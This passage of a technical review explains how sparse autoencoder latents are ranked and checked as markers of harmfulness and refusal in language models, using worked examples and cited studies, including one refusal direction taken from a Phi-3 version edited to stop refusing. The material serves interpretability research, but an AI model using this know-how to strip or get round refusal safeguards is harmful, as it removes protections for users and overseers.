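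To make the selection stricter, Ferrando and colleagues computed $s_j$ separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by its lowest score. A latent that scores 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth therefore ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four. They also dropped every latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The best latents were in the middle layers. Although the SAEs were trained on the base model, steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the top "unknown" latent made it decline almost every question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the information.

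The same design can be used for harmful requests by replacing the types of entity with categories of harm. A latent specific to weapons then gets a low score. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) adapts the separation score to refusal and reads the latents at the template token just before the reply.

Subtracting firing rates is not the only way to compare them. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, measures how much one learns about which dataset a text came from by seeing whether the latent fires. With firing rates $p$ and $q$ in the two datasets, the score is

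$$j(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A latent that fires on 50% of harmful and 40% of harmless prompts has a separation score of 0.10, and so does one that fires on 10% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones. Morise's measure gives 0.007 bits for the first latent and 0.052 for the second, because the prompt is always harmful when the second one fires.

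Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, come closest to using the raw sum. They sum each latent's activations over all tokens of a text, convert the total to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise, and train a classifier on the results. They made this their default because it needs less computation than selecting the strongest latents on each token and usually classifies about as well. Their goal is to classify texts, though, and a classifier that uses thousands of latents can succeed even if no single latent represents harm.

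*Finding features causally upstream of refusal* sums a gradient-based score, rather than activations, over all tokens of the prompt. A latent's score on a token is the dot product of its decoder vector with the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would most strongly change the refusal direction's strength in a later layer. The post describes the sum as a proxy that worked in practice but might not be the best one.

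### How the rules disagree

The choice of rule matters a lot. In a hypothetical example, there are 100 harmful prompts of 20 tokens each and 100 harmless prompts of 10 tokens each.

- Latent A fires at 0.5 on every token of every prompt.
- Latent B fires once, at 4.0, on 90 of the harmful prompts and 2 of the harmless ones.
- Latent C fires at 9.0 on five tokens in each of 10 harmful prompts, and nowhere else.

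A prompt counts toward the firing rate if the latent is active on any of its tokens. The last three columns show the harmful value minus the harmless value.

| Latent | Harmful sum | Harmless sum | Sums | Token means | Firing rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 360 | 8 | 352 | 0.172 | 0.88 |
| C | 450 | 0 | 450 | 0.225 | 0.10 |

The sums rank the latents A, C, B. The token means rank them C, B, A, and the firing rates B, C, A. Only the firing rates put B first, and B is the latent that best separates the two datasets. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) uses even simpler rules to find latents for toxic text, taking the five with the strongest activations or the ten that fire on the most tokens. Those rules wouldn't rank B first in this example either, because C has the strongest activation and A fires on the most tokens.

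Latent A tops the ranking by sums only because the harmful prompts are twice as long. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this advantage, but length can still affect the ranking in other ways. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports latents in Gemma 2 2B that track how far a token is from the start of the text. Suppose such a latent is 0.1 on the first token, 0.2 on the second, and so on. Its mean is 1.05 on the 20-token prompts and 0.55 on the 10-token prompts. The difference of 0.5 is more than twice that of latent C, although the latent carries no information about the request except its length. Using only the last token increases the difference to 1.0, since the values there are 2.0 and 1.0.

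Firing rates can also depend on prompt length. A latent that fires at random on 2% of tokens is active somewhere in about 33% of the 20-token prompts and 18% of the 10-token prompts. Its separation score is therefore 0.15, which is higher than C's. Ferrando and colleagues avoid this problem by reading one token per name. Matching prompt lengths before computing any score is more reliable.

Latent C fires on only 10% of the harmful prompts, but it ranks above B by sum and by token mean because it fires so strongly on them. If it fired at 18 instead of 9, its sum would double and its firing rate would stay the same. It may well be a good latent for one topic, such as explosives, but it is a poor candidate for harmfulness in general.

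Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use a score between these extremes. They take the latent's highest activation in each text, so that repeats within a text add nothing, and divide the difference in means by the spread of the values:

$$d_j = \frac{\bar a_j^{\,1} - \bar a_j^{\,2}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Here $\bar a_j^{\,1}$ and $\bar a_j^{\,2}$ are the average highest activations in the two datasets, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ combines their standard deviations. This score is Cohen's $d$, a common measure of effect size. In the example, it is 3.7 for B and 0.47 for C. Doubling C's activations would not change its score, because the difference between the averages and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ would both double.

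Latent A would fail the 2% filter. Sun and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. When they removed the directions these latents represent from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned far fewer of them. So these latents reflect something in the model's residual stream and are not an accident of training. Some seem to follow whatever the current text is about. Two latents with nearly opposite directions alternated as one text moved between casino facts and a search for a buyer, and as another moved between healthcare and a press conference. A latent like this could rank high on one pair of datasets and represent something else on the next.

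The filter has to use firing rates from general text. In the example, latent B is the best latent but fires on 92 of the 3,000 tokens, or about 3%, so a 2% limit applied to the contrast datasets would remove it.

### Fixed tokens and the scale of activations

The start-of-text token has the same abnormally large activation in every prompt, because nothing precedes it. This activation cancels exactly in a difference of sums if both sides have the same number of prompts. But with 110 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a latent that fires at 50 on this token and nowhere else would get a difference of 500, as much as latent A.

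Token means have a different problem: they make the same latent look like a strong marker of harmless requests, because it averages 2.5 per token on the 20-token prompts and 5 on the 10-token prompts. Leaving the token out of both the sums and the token counts solves both problems. The researcher should also leave out the template tokens that open the user's turn, because they come before the request too. Many SAEs were not trained on these tokens, so their latents may not mean much there anyway. Activations on the template tokens after the request can differ between prompts, so the researcher should keep those tokens when looking for refusal.

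Comparing sums across latents also assumes that an activation of 1 adds equally to the residual stream for every latent. Latent $j$ adds a vector of length $z_j \lVert d_j \rVert$, where $d_j$ is its decoder vector. In a ReLU SAE, doubling a latent's encoder weights and bias and halving its decoder vector doubles $\Delta_j$ without changing any reconstruction. If the decoder vectors differ in length, the researcher should rank by $\Delta_j \lVert d_j \rVert$. With decoder lengths of 0.2, 1 and 0.5 for A, B and C, the sums of 500, 352 and 450 become 100, 352 and 225, so B ranks first.

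Many SAEs fix all decoder vectors at length 1, which makes this correction unnecessary within one SAE. Comparisons between SAEs still need care. Morise used a wider range of steering strengths for Gemma than for Llama and warns that the two scales are not directly comparable, because the SAEs normalise activations differently. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides each latent's activation by its own typical size on the training prompts,

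$$\sigma_j = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i a_j(x_i)^2 + 10^{-12}},$$

and removes latents for which $\sigma_j$ is almost zero. Without that last step, dividing by a tiny number could turn noise into a high score.

### Topic and wording

None of these corrections helps if the datasets differ in something besides harm. Every rule ranks latents by how well they distinguish the two sets of prompts, and a latent that tracks another difference can do that perfectly. Ma and colleagues got consistent results when they ranked latents by Cohen's $d$, by AUROC and by a ratio of firing frequencies, so changing the score is unlikely to compensate for a flawed pair of datasets.

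In the biology prompts of Bricken and colleagues, formatting instructions were correlated with harmlessness, although they do not make a request safe. One latent that their classifier used as evidence of harmlessness fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count and italic headers. In three of their synthetic datasets, it was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless. They noticed the flaw by reading the texts on which the latent fired, and they regard finding such flaws in labelled data as one of the best uses for latents.

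A latent can also rank highly because it detects a topic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) ranks the 32,768 latents of a Qwen3-1.7B SAE by the standardised gap between their mean activations on two sets of questions. In a comparison of questions the model had answered wrongly with those it had answered correctly, the top latent detected words about winning awards and fired on 22% of the wrong answers. The next ones included a latent for the Nobel Prize and one for phrases that give a date. The search for latents that mark refusals was more successful, but most of those it found responded to wording, such as apologies, hedges and formal official language.

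*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that a latent distinguishing AI-written from human-written text fired most strongly on punctuation, an even shallower cue. A probe trained directly on the model's activations did too, which suggests that the cue came from the data and not from the SAE.

An SAE may still make the problem worse. Ma and colleagues studied reasoning, where researchers often look for latents that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on direct answers. They describe an activation as

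$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is a cue that recurs in most solutions, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one solution to the next, spread over $m$ other perpendicular directions. They then ask what survives when a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ applies to every direction. The penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of each component and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

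With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cutoff is 0.25. The cue has size 1, so 0.75 of it remains. The varying part has a total size of about 1, but if $m = 100$, each of its components is typically about 0.1, which is below the cutoff, so almost all of them are set to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a bound under which at most 1.4% of its squared length remains, compared with at most 48% for $m = 16$. A real SAE is more complicated, and they offer the calculation as motivation. If harmful requests resemble reasoning in this respect, an SAE would tend to have a latent for a phrase that many of them share, and to lose much of what they have in common beyond their wording.

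Their experiments support the same conclusion. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$, found the words that activated each one most strongly, and inserted a few of those words into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. For the remaining latents, they asked a language model to write counterexamples, and no latent met their criteria for representing reasoning. A researcher can apply the same test to refusal by inserting a latent's top words into harmless requests. If the latent fires on "how do I kill a stuck process?", it probably responds to the word "kill".

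The better solution is to match the prompts from the start. Park and colleagues' paired requests about cannabis and tomatoes, for example, have the same length and sentence form and share most of their vocabulary. A latent for cannabis would still rank high if that were the only pair, because the swapped words differ. It therefore helps to combine pairs from many categories of harm and rank each latent by its lowest score across those categories, as Ferrando and colleagues do with types of entity.

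### Held-out prompts

Ranking tens of thousands of latents always produces a top ten, even if the two datasets differ only by chance. Researchers therefore have to score the selected latents again on prompts not used to select them. Ferrando and colleagues used half of their entities for selection, 10% for choosing settings and 40% for testing. They also checked the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" latents fired more often on these titles and the "known" latents fired less often.

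Collections of harmful requests contain many near-copies, so a random split can put one copy in the selection set and another in the test set, which makes the test too easy. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, which uses 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, groups exact and near duplicates before splitting. It also keeps all altered versions of a prompt on the same side of the split and does not use test results to choose latents.

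Even when a dataset is split cleanly, both parts share its flaws. Bricken and colleagues found the formatting latent in several synthetic datasets, so it would also have looked predictive on a held-out portion of any one of them. When they removed the latent and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but not on a separate one called "human". Taking each latent's highest activation over the prompt worked best on the synthetic data, while using only the last token worked best on the "human" set. They suggest that taking the highest activation overfits, since it gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt. A check on prompts from a different source is therefore more informative than a larger test set from the same source.

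When a latent disagrees with a dataset's label, the label is sometimes wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labelled as grammatical but that a latent and a probe both confidently classified correctly. If a harmful-request latent fires on a prompt labelled "harmless", a researcher should read the prompt before concluding that the latent misfired.

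### Separating harmfulness from refusal with four pools

Even if the prompts match in length, topic and wording, and the ranking holds up on new data, the top latent could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In practice, comparing harmful with harmless prompts means comparing the harmful-refused pool with the benign-complied pool, and these pools differ in both properties.

Latents H and R are two more invented examples. Latent H responds to harmfulness, whether or not the model refuses. Its mean activation is 4 on harmful-refused and harmful-complied prompts and 0 on benign-refused and benign-complied prompts. Latent R responds to refusal, whether or not the request is harmful. Its mean activation is 4 on both refused pools and 0 on both complied pools.

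| Contrast | Property that differs | Latent H | Latent R |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful-refused minus benign-complied | both | 4 | 4 |
| harmful-complied minus benign-complied | harmfulness | 4 | 0 |
| benign-refused minus benign-complied | refusal | 0 | 4 |

Adding prompts to the two usual pools would only give more precise values for the two 4s in the first row. The difference in the second row can only come from harmfulness, because the model complies with every prompt, and the difference in the third row can only come from refusal, because every prompt is harmless.

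Both of these contrasts leave out the harmful-refused pool, and some latents fire only there. A latent with a mean of 4 in that pool and 0 in the other three scores 4 in the first row and 0 in the other two. It responds to harmful requests that the model refuses, but not to harm or refusal alone. To find it, a researcher also has to subtract the harmful-complied mean and, separately, the benign-refused mean from the harmful-refused mean. Both differences are 4 for this latent, compared with 0 and 4 for latent H and 4 and 0 for latent R.

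Joad and colleagues define all four pools but select latents using only harmful-refused and benign-complied prompts, to exclude cases where the model already behaves abnormally, such as over-refusal. This also excludes the only prompts that could distinguish H from R. Reading the latents just before the reply partly compensates, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations there cluster more by refusal than by harmfulness. However, a latent at that position may still represent harm, and the selection score alone would not reveal it.

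The two mismatched pools, harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses, are hard to fill. If a model refuses 98% of 1,000 harmful prompts and answers 97% of 1,000 harmless ones, the pools contain 20 and 30 prompts. Joad and colleagues test their interventions on 50 prompts from each pool. At these rates, finding 50 harmful prompts that the model answers would take 2,500 harmful prompts.

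Small pools of prompts make chance results likely. Suppose that 1,000 latents each fire on 10% of prompts regardless of content. On average, two or three of them will fire on at least 7 of the 20 harmful-complied prompts by chance. In a ranking of all latents, they would look like promising candidates for harmfulness.

The prompts in these pools are also unusual. The model may answer a harmful request because it failed to detect the harm, and then even a perfect harmfulness latent should not activate. If this happens in half of the harmful-complied prompts, latent H's mean on them falls from 4 to 2. Mislabelled prompts also collect in this pool. If 1% of the 1,000 harmful prompts are actually harmless, the model will probably answer those 10, and they could make up half of the 20 harmful-complied prompts.

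The benign-refused pool has the opposite bias. Many of its prompts are XSTest questions, which contain alarming words. A latent for violent words would fire on those questions and on the harmful-refused prompts, but rarely on ordinary harmless ones, so it would look like latent R. Comparing the benign-refused prompts with XSTest questions that the model answered reduces this problem, because both groups contain alarming words.

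With so few prompts, the mismatched pools are better for checking a shortlist than for searching all latents. A researcher can pick the 20 best latents using the two large pools, then check how each behaves on the small ones. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of harmful-refused prompts and 2% of benign-complied prompts. It should fire on about 18 of 20 harmful-complied prompts if it tracks harmfulness, and on almost none if it tracks refusal. Twenty prompts are enough to see a difference that large, even if a few are mislabeled.

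## Comparing latents with the refusal direction

A refusal direction and a ranking of latents both come from the same activations. The direction equals a weighted sum of the latents' decoder vectors plus an error, where each latent's weight is its difference in mean activation. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each latent contributes to the direction and how much of the direction the SAE misses.

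### Writing the direction as a sum of latents

Take one layer and one token position, such as the last template token. For each prompt $p$, the SAE splits the activation at that position into

$$x(p) = \sum_j z_j(p)\,d_j + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(p).$$

The decoder vectors $d_j$ and the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ are the same for every prompt. Averaging over the harmful prompts therefore replaces $z_j(p)$ and $\varepsilon(p)$ with their averages and changes nothing else. The harmless prompts give an equation of the same form. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias and leaves

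$$r = \sum_j \delta_j\, d_j + \left(\bar\varepsilon_{\text{harmful}} - \bar\varepsilon_{\text{harmless}}\right), \qquad \delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{harmless}}.$$

The left side is the difference in means, which Arditi and colleagues use as the refusal direction. On the right, $\delta_j$ is the difference in mean activation at a single position, one of the ranking scores from the previous section. Ranking latents by this score amounts to sorting the terms of the refusal direction by their weights.

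The equation holds for any SAE, even a useless one. If the latents never fired, the error term would contain the whole direction. An SAE explains the direction only if the error difference is small and a few readable latents make up most of the sum.

The SAE's reconstruction error may well contain part of the harm signal. In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. One possible reason is that the SAEs fail to reproduce part of the signal.

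Every latent with a non-zero $\delta_j$ adds its decoder vector to the direction, whatever the latent responds to. For example, a direction computed from AdvBench and Alpaca prompts could include a latent for final punctuation. Such contributions are much easier to see in a list of latents than in a vector of 4,096 numbers.

### Cosine, activation difference and contribution

A latent can be "close to the refusal direction" in three senses. Let $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$ be the refusal direction scaled to length 1.

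- The cosine of $d_j$ with $r$ measures whether the latent's decoder vector points the same way as the direction. It does not depend on whether the latent ever fires.
- The activation difference $\delta_j$ measures how much more active the latent is on harmful prompts. It does not depend on where the decoder vector points.
- The contribution, $c_j = \delta_j\,(d_j \cdot \hat r)$, measures how much of the direction's length the latent supplies.

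Taking the dot product of the whole equation with $\hat r$ shows that the contributions add up:

$$\lVert r \rVert = \sum_j c_j + \left(\bar\varepsilon_{\text{harmful}} - \bar\varepsilon_{\text{harmless}}\right)\cdot \hat r.$$

For example, suppose activations have only two numbers, the SAE has three latents, and the mean errors differ by $(0.2, -0.4)$.

| Latent | Decoder vector | Mean on harmful | Mean on harmless | $\delta_j$ | Cosine | Contribution |
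|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The three latents add $(0, 5)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. Adding the error gives $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. The latents contribute a total of 5.2 to this length, and the error contributes $-0.2$. Latent C fires less on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but it contributes nothing because its decoder vector is perpendicular to $r$.

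A latent that fires mainly on harmless prompts can still have a positive contribution. Its difference is negative, and if its decoder vector points away from $r$, the dot product is also negative, so their product is positive. Unlike activation sums, contributions need no correction for the length of the decoder vectors.

The measures can disagree much more than they do in this table. Suppose nine latents have perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1, each has an activation difference of 1, and there is no error. The direction is then the sum of nine perpendicular vectors and has length $\sqrt 9 = 3$. Each latent has a cosine of $1/3 \approx 0.33$ with the direction and contributes a ninth of the direction's length. A search for a latent with a cosine of at least 0.8 would find none, even though the nine together reproduce the direction exactly. With $n$ such latents, the cosine is $1/\sqrt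 n$, which is only 0.1 for 100 latents.

A tenth latent might never fire on these prompts even though its decoder vector points exactly along $r$. Its cosine with $r$ would be 1, the highest possible, but its activation difference and contribution would both be 0.

Silent latents of this kind occur, at least in small artificial networks. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network to compress 32 known features into 8 numbers, and it represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained SAEs on the network's activations, matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the highest absolute cosine, and presented each feature alone 500 times. In the better of two SAEs, every feature had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90, but two of the matched latents, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired for their feature. In a deliberately worse SAE, 3 of 18 matches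 were silent.

The sign of the cosine explains the two near-perfect matches. The network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE had learned one latent per line. Since activations cannot be negative, the latent fired for one feature in the pair and never for the other. An absolute cosine hides this, but a signed cosine of $-0.9997$ would have revealed it. The sign does not identify every silent match, though. In the worse SAE, a match with a cosine of 0.924 was so near the TopK cutoff that it counted as silent on one operating system and not on another.

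Bal also tried the method with 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small, a real but old language model. Only seven concepts had a match above 0.90, and one of those seven latents never fired. A handful of latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. A researcher should therefore check that the latent nearest to a refusal direction is not also the nearest to directions for unrelated concepts, such as cooking or football, before treating it as a refusal latent.

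*EmoRSS* (2026), which deals with over-refusal triggered by emotional language, still ranks latents by the absolute cosine of their decoder vectors with a refusal direction and keeps the top $K$. The sign makes no difference there because the latents are used to define a subspace. It matters a lot when interpreting individual latents, since a latent with a strongly negative cosine may respond to harmless requests.

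Contributions also have weaknesses. If two latents have nearly parallel decoder vectors and differences of 6 and $-4$, they contribute about 6 and $-4$ to a direction of length 2, so each looks more important than their combined effect. Contributions also describe the gap between two sets of prompts, and a latent may account for much of that gap without affecting whether the model refuses.

### Encoding the prompts before subtracting

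Computing $r$ first and feeding it into the SAE's encoder to see which latents become active gives misleading answers, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*. Averaging and subtracting can be done before or after decoding with the same result, because the decoder is linear. This doesn't hold for the encoder, which adds a bias and removes negative values.

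One test used a Gemma Scope SAE to encode a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The most active latent, number 4888, had an activation of 95.04. When the SAE encoded a vector of zeros, latent 4888 still had an activation of 89.06, and four of the five most active latents were the same for both vectors. The corrigibility result therefore mainly reflected the encoder's bias.

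Ordinary activations have a large negative component along latent 4888's direction, and a bias of 86.20 brings the latent's value back to around zero. Nearly every activation has this component, so subtracting one average activation from another removes it and leaves the bias with nothing to offset. Scaling the difference up to the length of a normal activation does not restore the component.

Negative weights are another problem, because an encoder cannot output negative values. Of the latents that fired on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the target behaviour, so their $\delta_j$ was negative and the encoder outputs 0 for them. The encoder can also activate the wrong latent. Latent 14004 fired mainly on the prompts without corrigibility, and latent 3517 rarely fired on either set. Encoding the difference made latent 3517 look active because the two latents'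 decoder vectors have a cosine of $-0.82$, so pointing away from one is similar to pointing towards the other.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding each prompt separately and then subtracting, which gives exactly the $\delta_j$ in the equation above. They leave testing this to future work and warn that the SAE's error then enters twice, once for each set of prompts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a small SAE on the steering vectors themselves. This avoids the mismatch between activations and differences, but it produces a new set of latents, so it cannot show whether an existing latent belongs to the refusal direction.

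### Two training sets for the same model

The most direct comparison of latents with a refusal direction is an early one on a small model. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on activations from the middle of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, which has 24 layers. They used the Pile, which is mostly web text and other documents, for one SAE and LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and various chatbots, for the other.

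They kept everything else the same. Both were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 400 million tokens. They formatted even the Pile texts as user messages in the chat template, so both SAEs were trained on the template tokens.

The SAEs did not differ dramatically on the usual measures. On chat data, the chat-data SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations with an average of 57 active latents per token, while the web-text SAE explained 75% with an average of 75. On web text, the web-text SAE was ahead by a similar margin.

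The researchers then computed a refusal direction from the last-token activations of 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. For each SAE, they passed these activations through the SAE and took the difference in means of the reconstructions. This gives the sum $\sum_j \delta_j d_j$, which leaves out the reconstruction error. The vector from the chat-data SAE had a clearly higher cosine with the true refusal direction than the vector from the web-text SAE. It also had a lower squared error, which takes length into account. Since the web-text SAE used more latents per token on chat data, a stricter limit on active latents cannot explain why it did worse.

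A good reconstruction could still be a sum of thousands of small terms. Kissane and colleagues used the following procedure on each SAE to find out how many latents the direction needs.

1. They scaled the decoder vectors to length 1, so that the weights were comparable, and ranked the latents by the absolute value of $\delta_j$.
2. They took the top $k$ decoder vectors and fitted new weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ by linear regression, to bring the weighted sum as close as possible to the true direction.
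3. They recorded the remaining error for different values of $k$.

In symbols, the remaining error as a share of the direction's squared length is

$$E_k = \min_{w_1,\dots,w_k} \frac{\lVert r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i d_i \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

For a single latent, this is one minus its squared cosine with $r$. For perpendicular latents, the squared cosines add, so $E_k = 1 - k/9$ in the example with nine equal latents. New weights are necessary because decoder vectors normally overlap, so the best weight for one depends on which others are in the sum.

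It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to reach a lower error than the top latent from the chat-data SAE reached alone. For example, suppose that the single latent had a cosine of 0.8 with the refusal direction, which would leave an error of 0.36. Thirty-two mutually perpendicular latents with a cosine of 0.14 each would together leave a slightly higher error of 0.37.

The number of latents needed depends on the order in which they enter the sum. Since the ranking uses $\delta_j$, latents that differ strongly between the sets but don't point along the refusal direction take up places in the top 32. Ranking latents by contribution, or searching for the best-fitting set, might have reduced the number needed from the web-text SAE.

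Kissane and colleagues read the texts that most strongly activated each SAE's top three latents. They describe these readings as shallow and possibly flawed.

| Training text | Latent | $\delta_j$ | Where the latent fires most strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat data | 25840 | 1.55 | template tokens at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| Chat data | 16770 | 0.92 | the same, often for requests with sexual content |
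| Chat data | 11816 | −0.79 | template tokens at the end of a harmless request |
| Web text | 9542 | 1.18 | template tokens, but often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Web text | 26531 | 0.99 | line breaks and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | 12276 | −0.84 | template tokens at the end of a harmless request |

The texts and the regression showed that the web-text latents were a poor match, but a researcher could not have told this from the activation differences, which are of similar size in both halves of the table. Among the web-text SAE's latents, only the one for harmless requests appears much like its counterpart. The chemistry latent may be in the table because some harmful prompts are about chemistry, which would make it a topic latent of the kind that matched prompts are meant to exclude.

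In the chat-data SAE, latent 25840 also had the highest cosine similarity with the refusal direction, much higher than that of any latent in the web-text SAE. The highest in the web-text SAE was latent 25271, which is not among the top three by activation difference. It fires on or near harmful words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" and less often at the end of the request. The two measures therefore picked out the same latent only in the SAE that had a latent suited to the task.

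Latent 25840 looks like a refusal latent, but without prompts from the two mismatched pools, nothing rules out that it represents harmfulness instead.

### Why training data matters

Kissane and colleagues attribute the difference to rarity. Web text often mentions harm but seldom contains harmful instructions, and an SAE with 32,768 latents can give only some concepts their own latent. Suppose a dedicated latent would reduce the error by the same amount each time its concept occurs. A latent for a concept on one token in a thousand would then reduce the total error a hundred times as much as a latent for a concept on one token in 100,000. Training therefore favours the common concept, and the rare one ends up in the error term or spread over latents that serve other purposes.

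To compare the effects of data and model, the team trained two more SAEs on activations from the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one for each dataset, with the same tokens, settings and chat template. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text. It also contained a latent with a higher cosine similarity to that direction. For this task, the choice of text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or the chat model.

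An SAE trained only on the users' instructions from the chat data, without the replies, still beat the web-text SAE on this measure and many of the others, even though it used 100 million tokens instead of 400 million.

These results come from one small model, with one plain ReLU SAE per dataset. Without repeated training runs, it is unclear how much of the difference between two particular latents is due to chance. Kissane and colleagues call their post an interim report and say the results may not carry over to larger models, other model families or newer kinds of SAE. In line with these results, Krzyzanowski had found earlier that a refusal direction in another model, Gemma 2 2B, was spread over many latents of a Gemma Scope SAE trained on pre-training text.

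Base-model SAEs may not always be good enough. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE trained on the activations of two models together, to find latents specific to the chat model. These include latents for requests for harmful instructions, for sensitive content in general, and for the model having refused. An SAE trained only on the base model is unlikely to learn a latent for the model having refused. The Qwen result is easier to understand for a direction that contrasts harmful with harmless requests, because base models already distinguish the two. Even for that direction, Llorente-Saguer's results for Gemma 3 suggest that chat training changes some model families more than it may have changed Qwen 1.5.

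A much wider SAE is an alternative to better data, because it can devote latents to rare concepts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, about 64 times the width of the Qwen SAEs. This SAE was trained on the GPT-4o base model's activations on pre-training documents, then applied to chat conversations. The paper studies models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, so it does not show whether extra width would produce a clean refusal latent.

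Another alternative is to continue training an existing SAE on suitable text, which Kissane and colleagues list as future work and the Gemma Scope 2 team later did to build its chat SAEs. Very narrow data could have a drawback. In a reply below the post, one of the team guesses that an SAE trained almost entirely on refusals might use its spare latents for niche combinations of concepts.

### A refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini

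Also in 2024, neverix and colleagues decomposed a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Their post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, differs from the Qwen study in its method and in the source of the direction. They derived the direction from the weights of a version of Phi-3 that someone else had edited to stop it refusing, rather than by averaging activations on prompts.

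They used gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds a sparse sum step by step. It picks the decoder vector that best matches the target, adjusts the weights, and repeats this on what remains of the target until it has $k$ latents. The search never runs the encoder, so it avoids the bias problem that Mayne and colleagues describe, but it can pick silent latents. In the earlier example with nine latents and a silent tenth one, gradient pursuit would pick the tenth first and stop, because that latent reconstructs the target perfectly even though it never fires.

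With $k = 2$, the algorithm used decoder geometry to choose two latents, which neverix and colleagues interpreted as related to refusal based on the texts that activate them most strongly. One of them seems to activate more on apologies. The team also encoded harmful and harmless texts individually and subtracted the average activations. The same two latents had the largest differences, so they probably do activate on such texts. A third method, the sparse-coding algorithm FISTA, also found them after some tuning.

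It is less clear how many latents the direction needs. Three gave the smallest distance to the original direction, but four worked best overall when the team tested the reconstructions in interventions on the model. Results got worse with more or fewer latents. The team also cautions that a direction taken from edited weights may not be the best one to decompose, and that the safety scores came from a single judging model on 100 samples.

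Kissane and colleagues note that this differs from their own result, as the Phi-3 latents had to be combined to compete with the refusal direction, while one latent was enough in Qwen. Training data alone does not explain the difference, because the Phi-3 SAEs were also trained on instruction data, some of it generated by Phi-3. The models, SAEs and origins of the directions all differed, so the two studies do not show how many latents a refusal direction usually requires.

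The number of latents seems to vary between concepts, even within one model. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind decomposed steering vectors for GPT-2 XL. For anger, they found a single latent that improved on the original vector. For weddings, the results were mixed, and they could only partly interpret the vector.

### Larger models and newer SAEs

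Later work covers parts of this question on other models, but without training matched SAEs on different text. Joad and colleagues rebuilt refusal directions from the top refusal latents in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, with average cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97. These cosines are higher than one would expect if SAEs in general did as poorly as the web-text SAE.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a less tidy picture. It uses Qwen3-1.7B with an SAE from Qwen-Scope, and its refusals are of a different kind: the model declines questions about events after its training data ends, usually with a sentence that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff". The direction comes from a probe that separates these refusals from wrong answers. The study ranks the latents in three ways:

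- by how strongly the encoder responds to the direction itself, scaled to the length of a normal activation;
- by how well the decoder vector aligns with the direction;
- by the standardised difference in activation between refusals and wrong answers.

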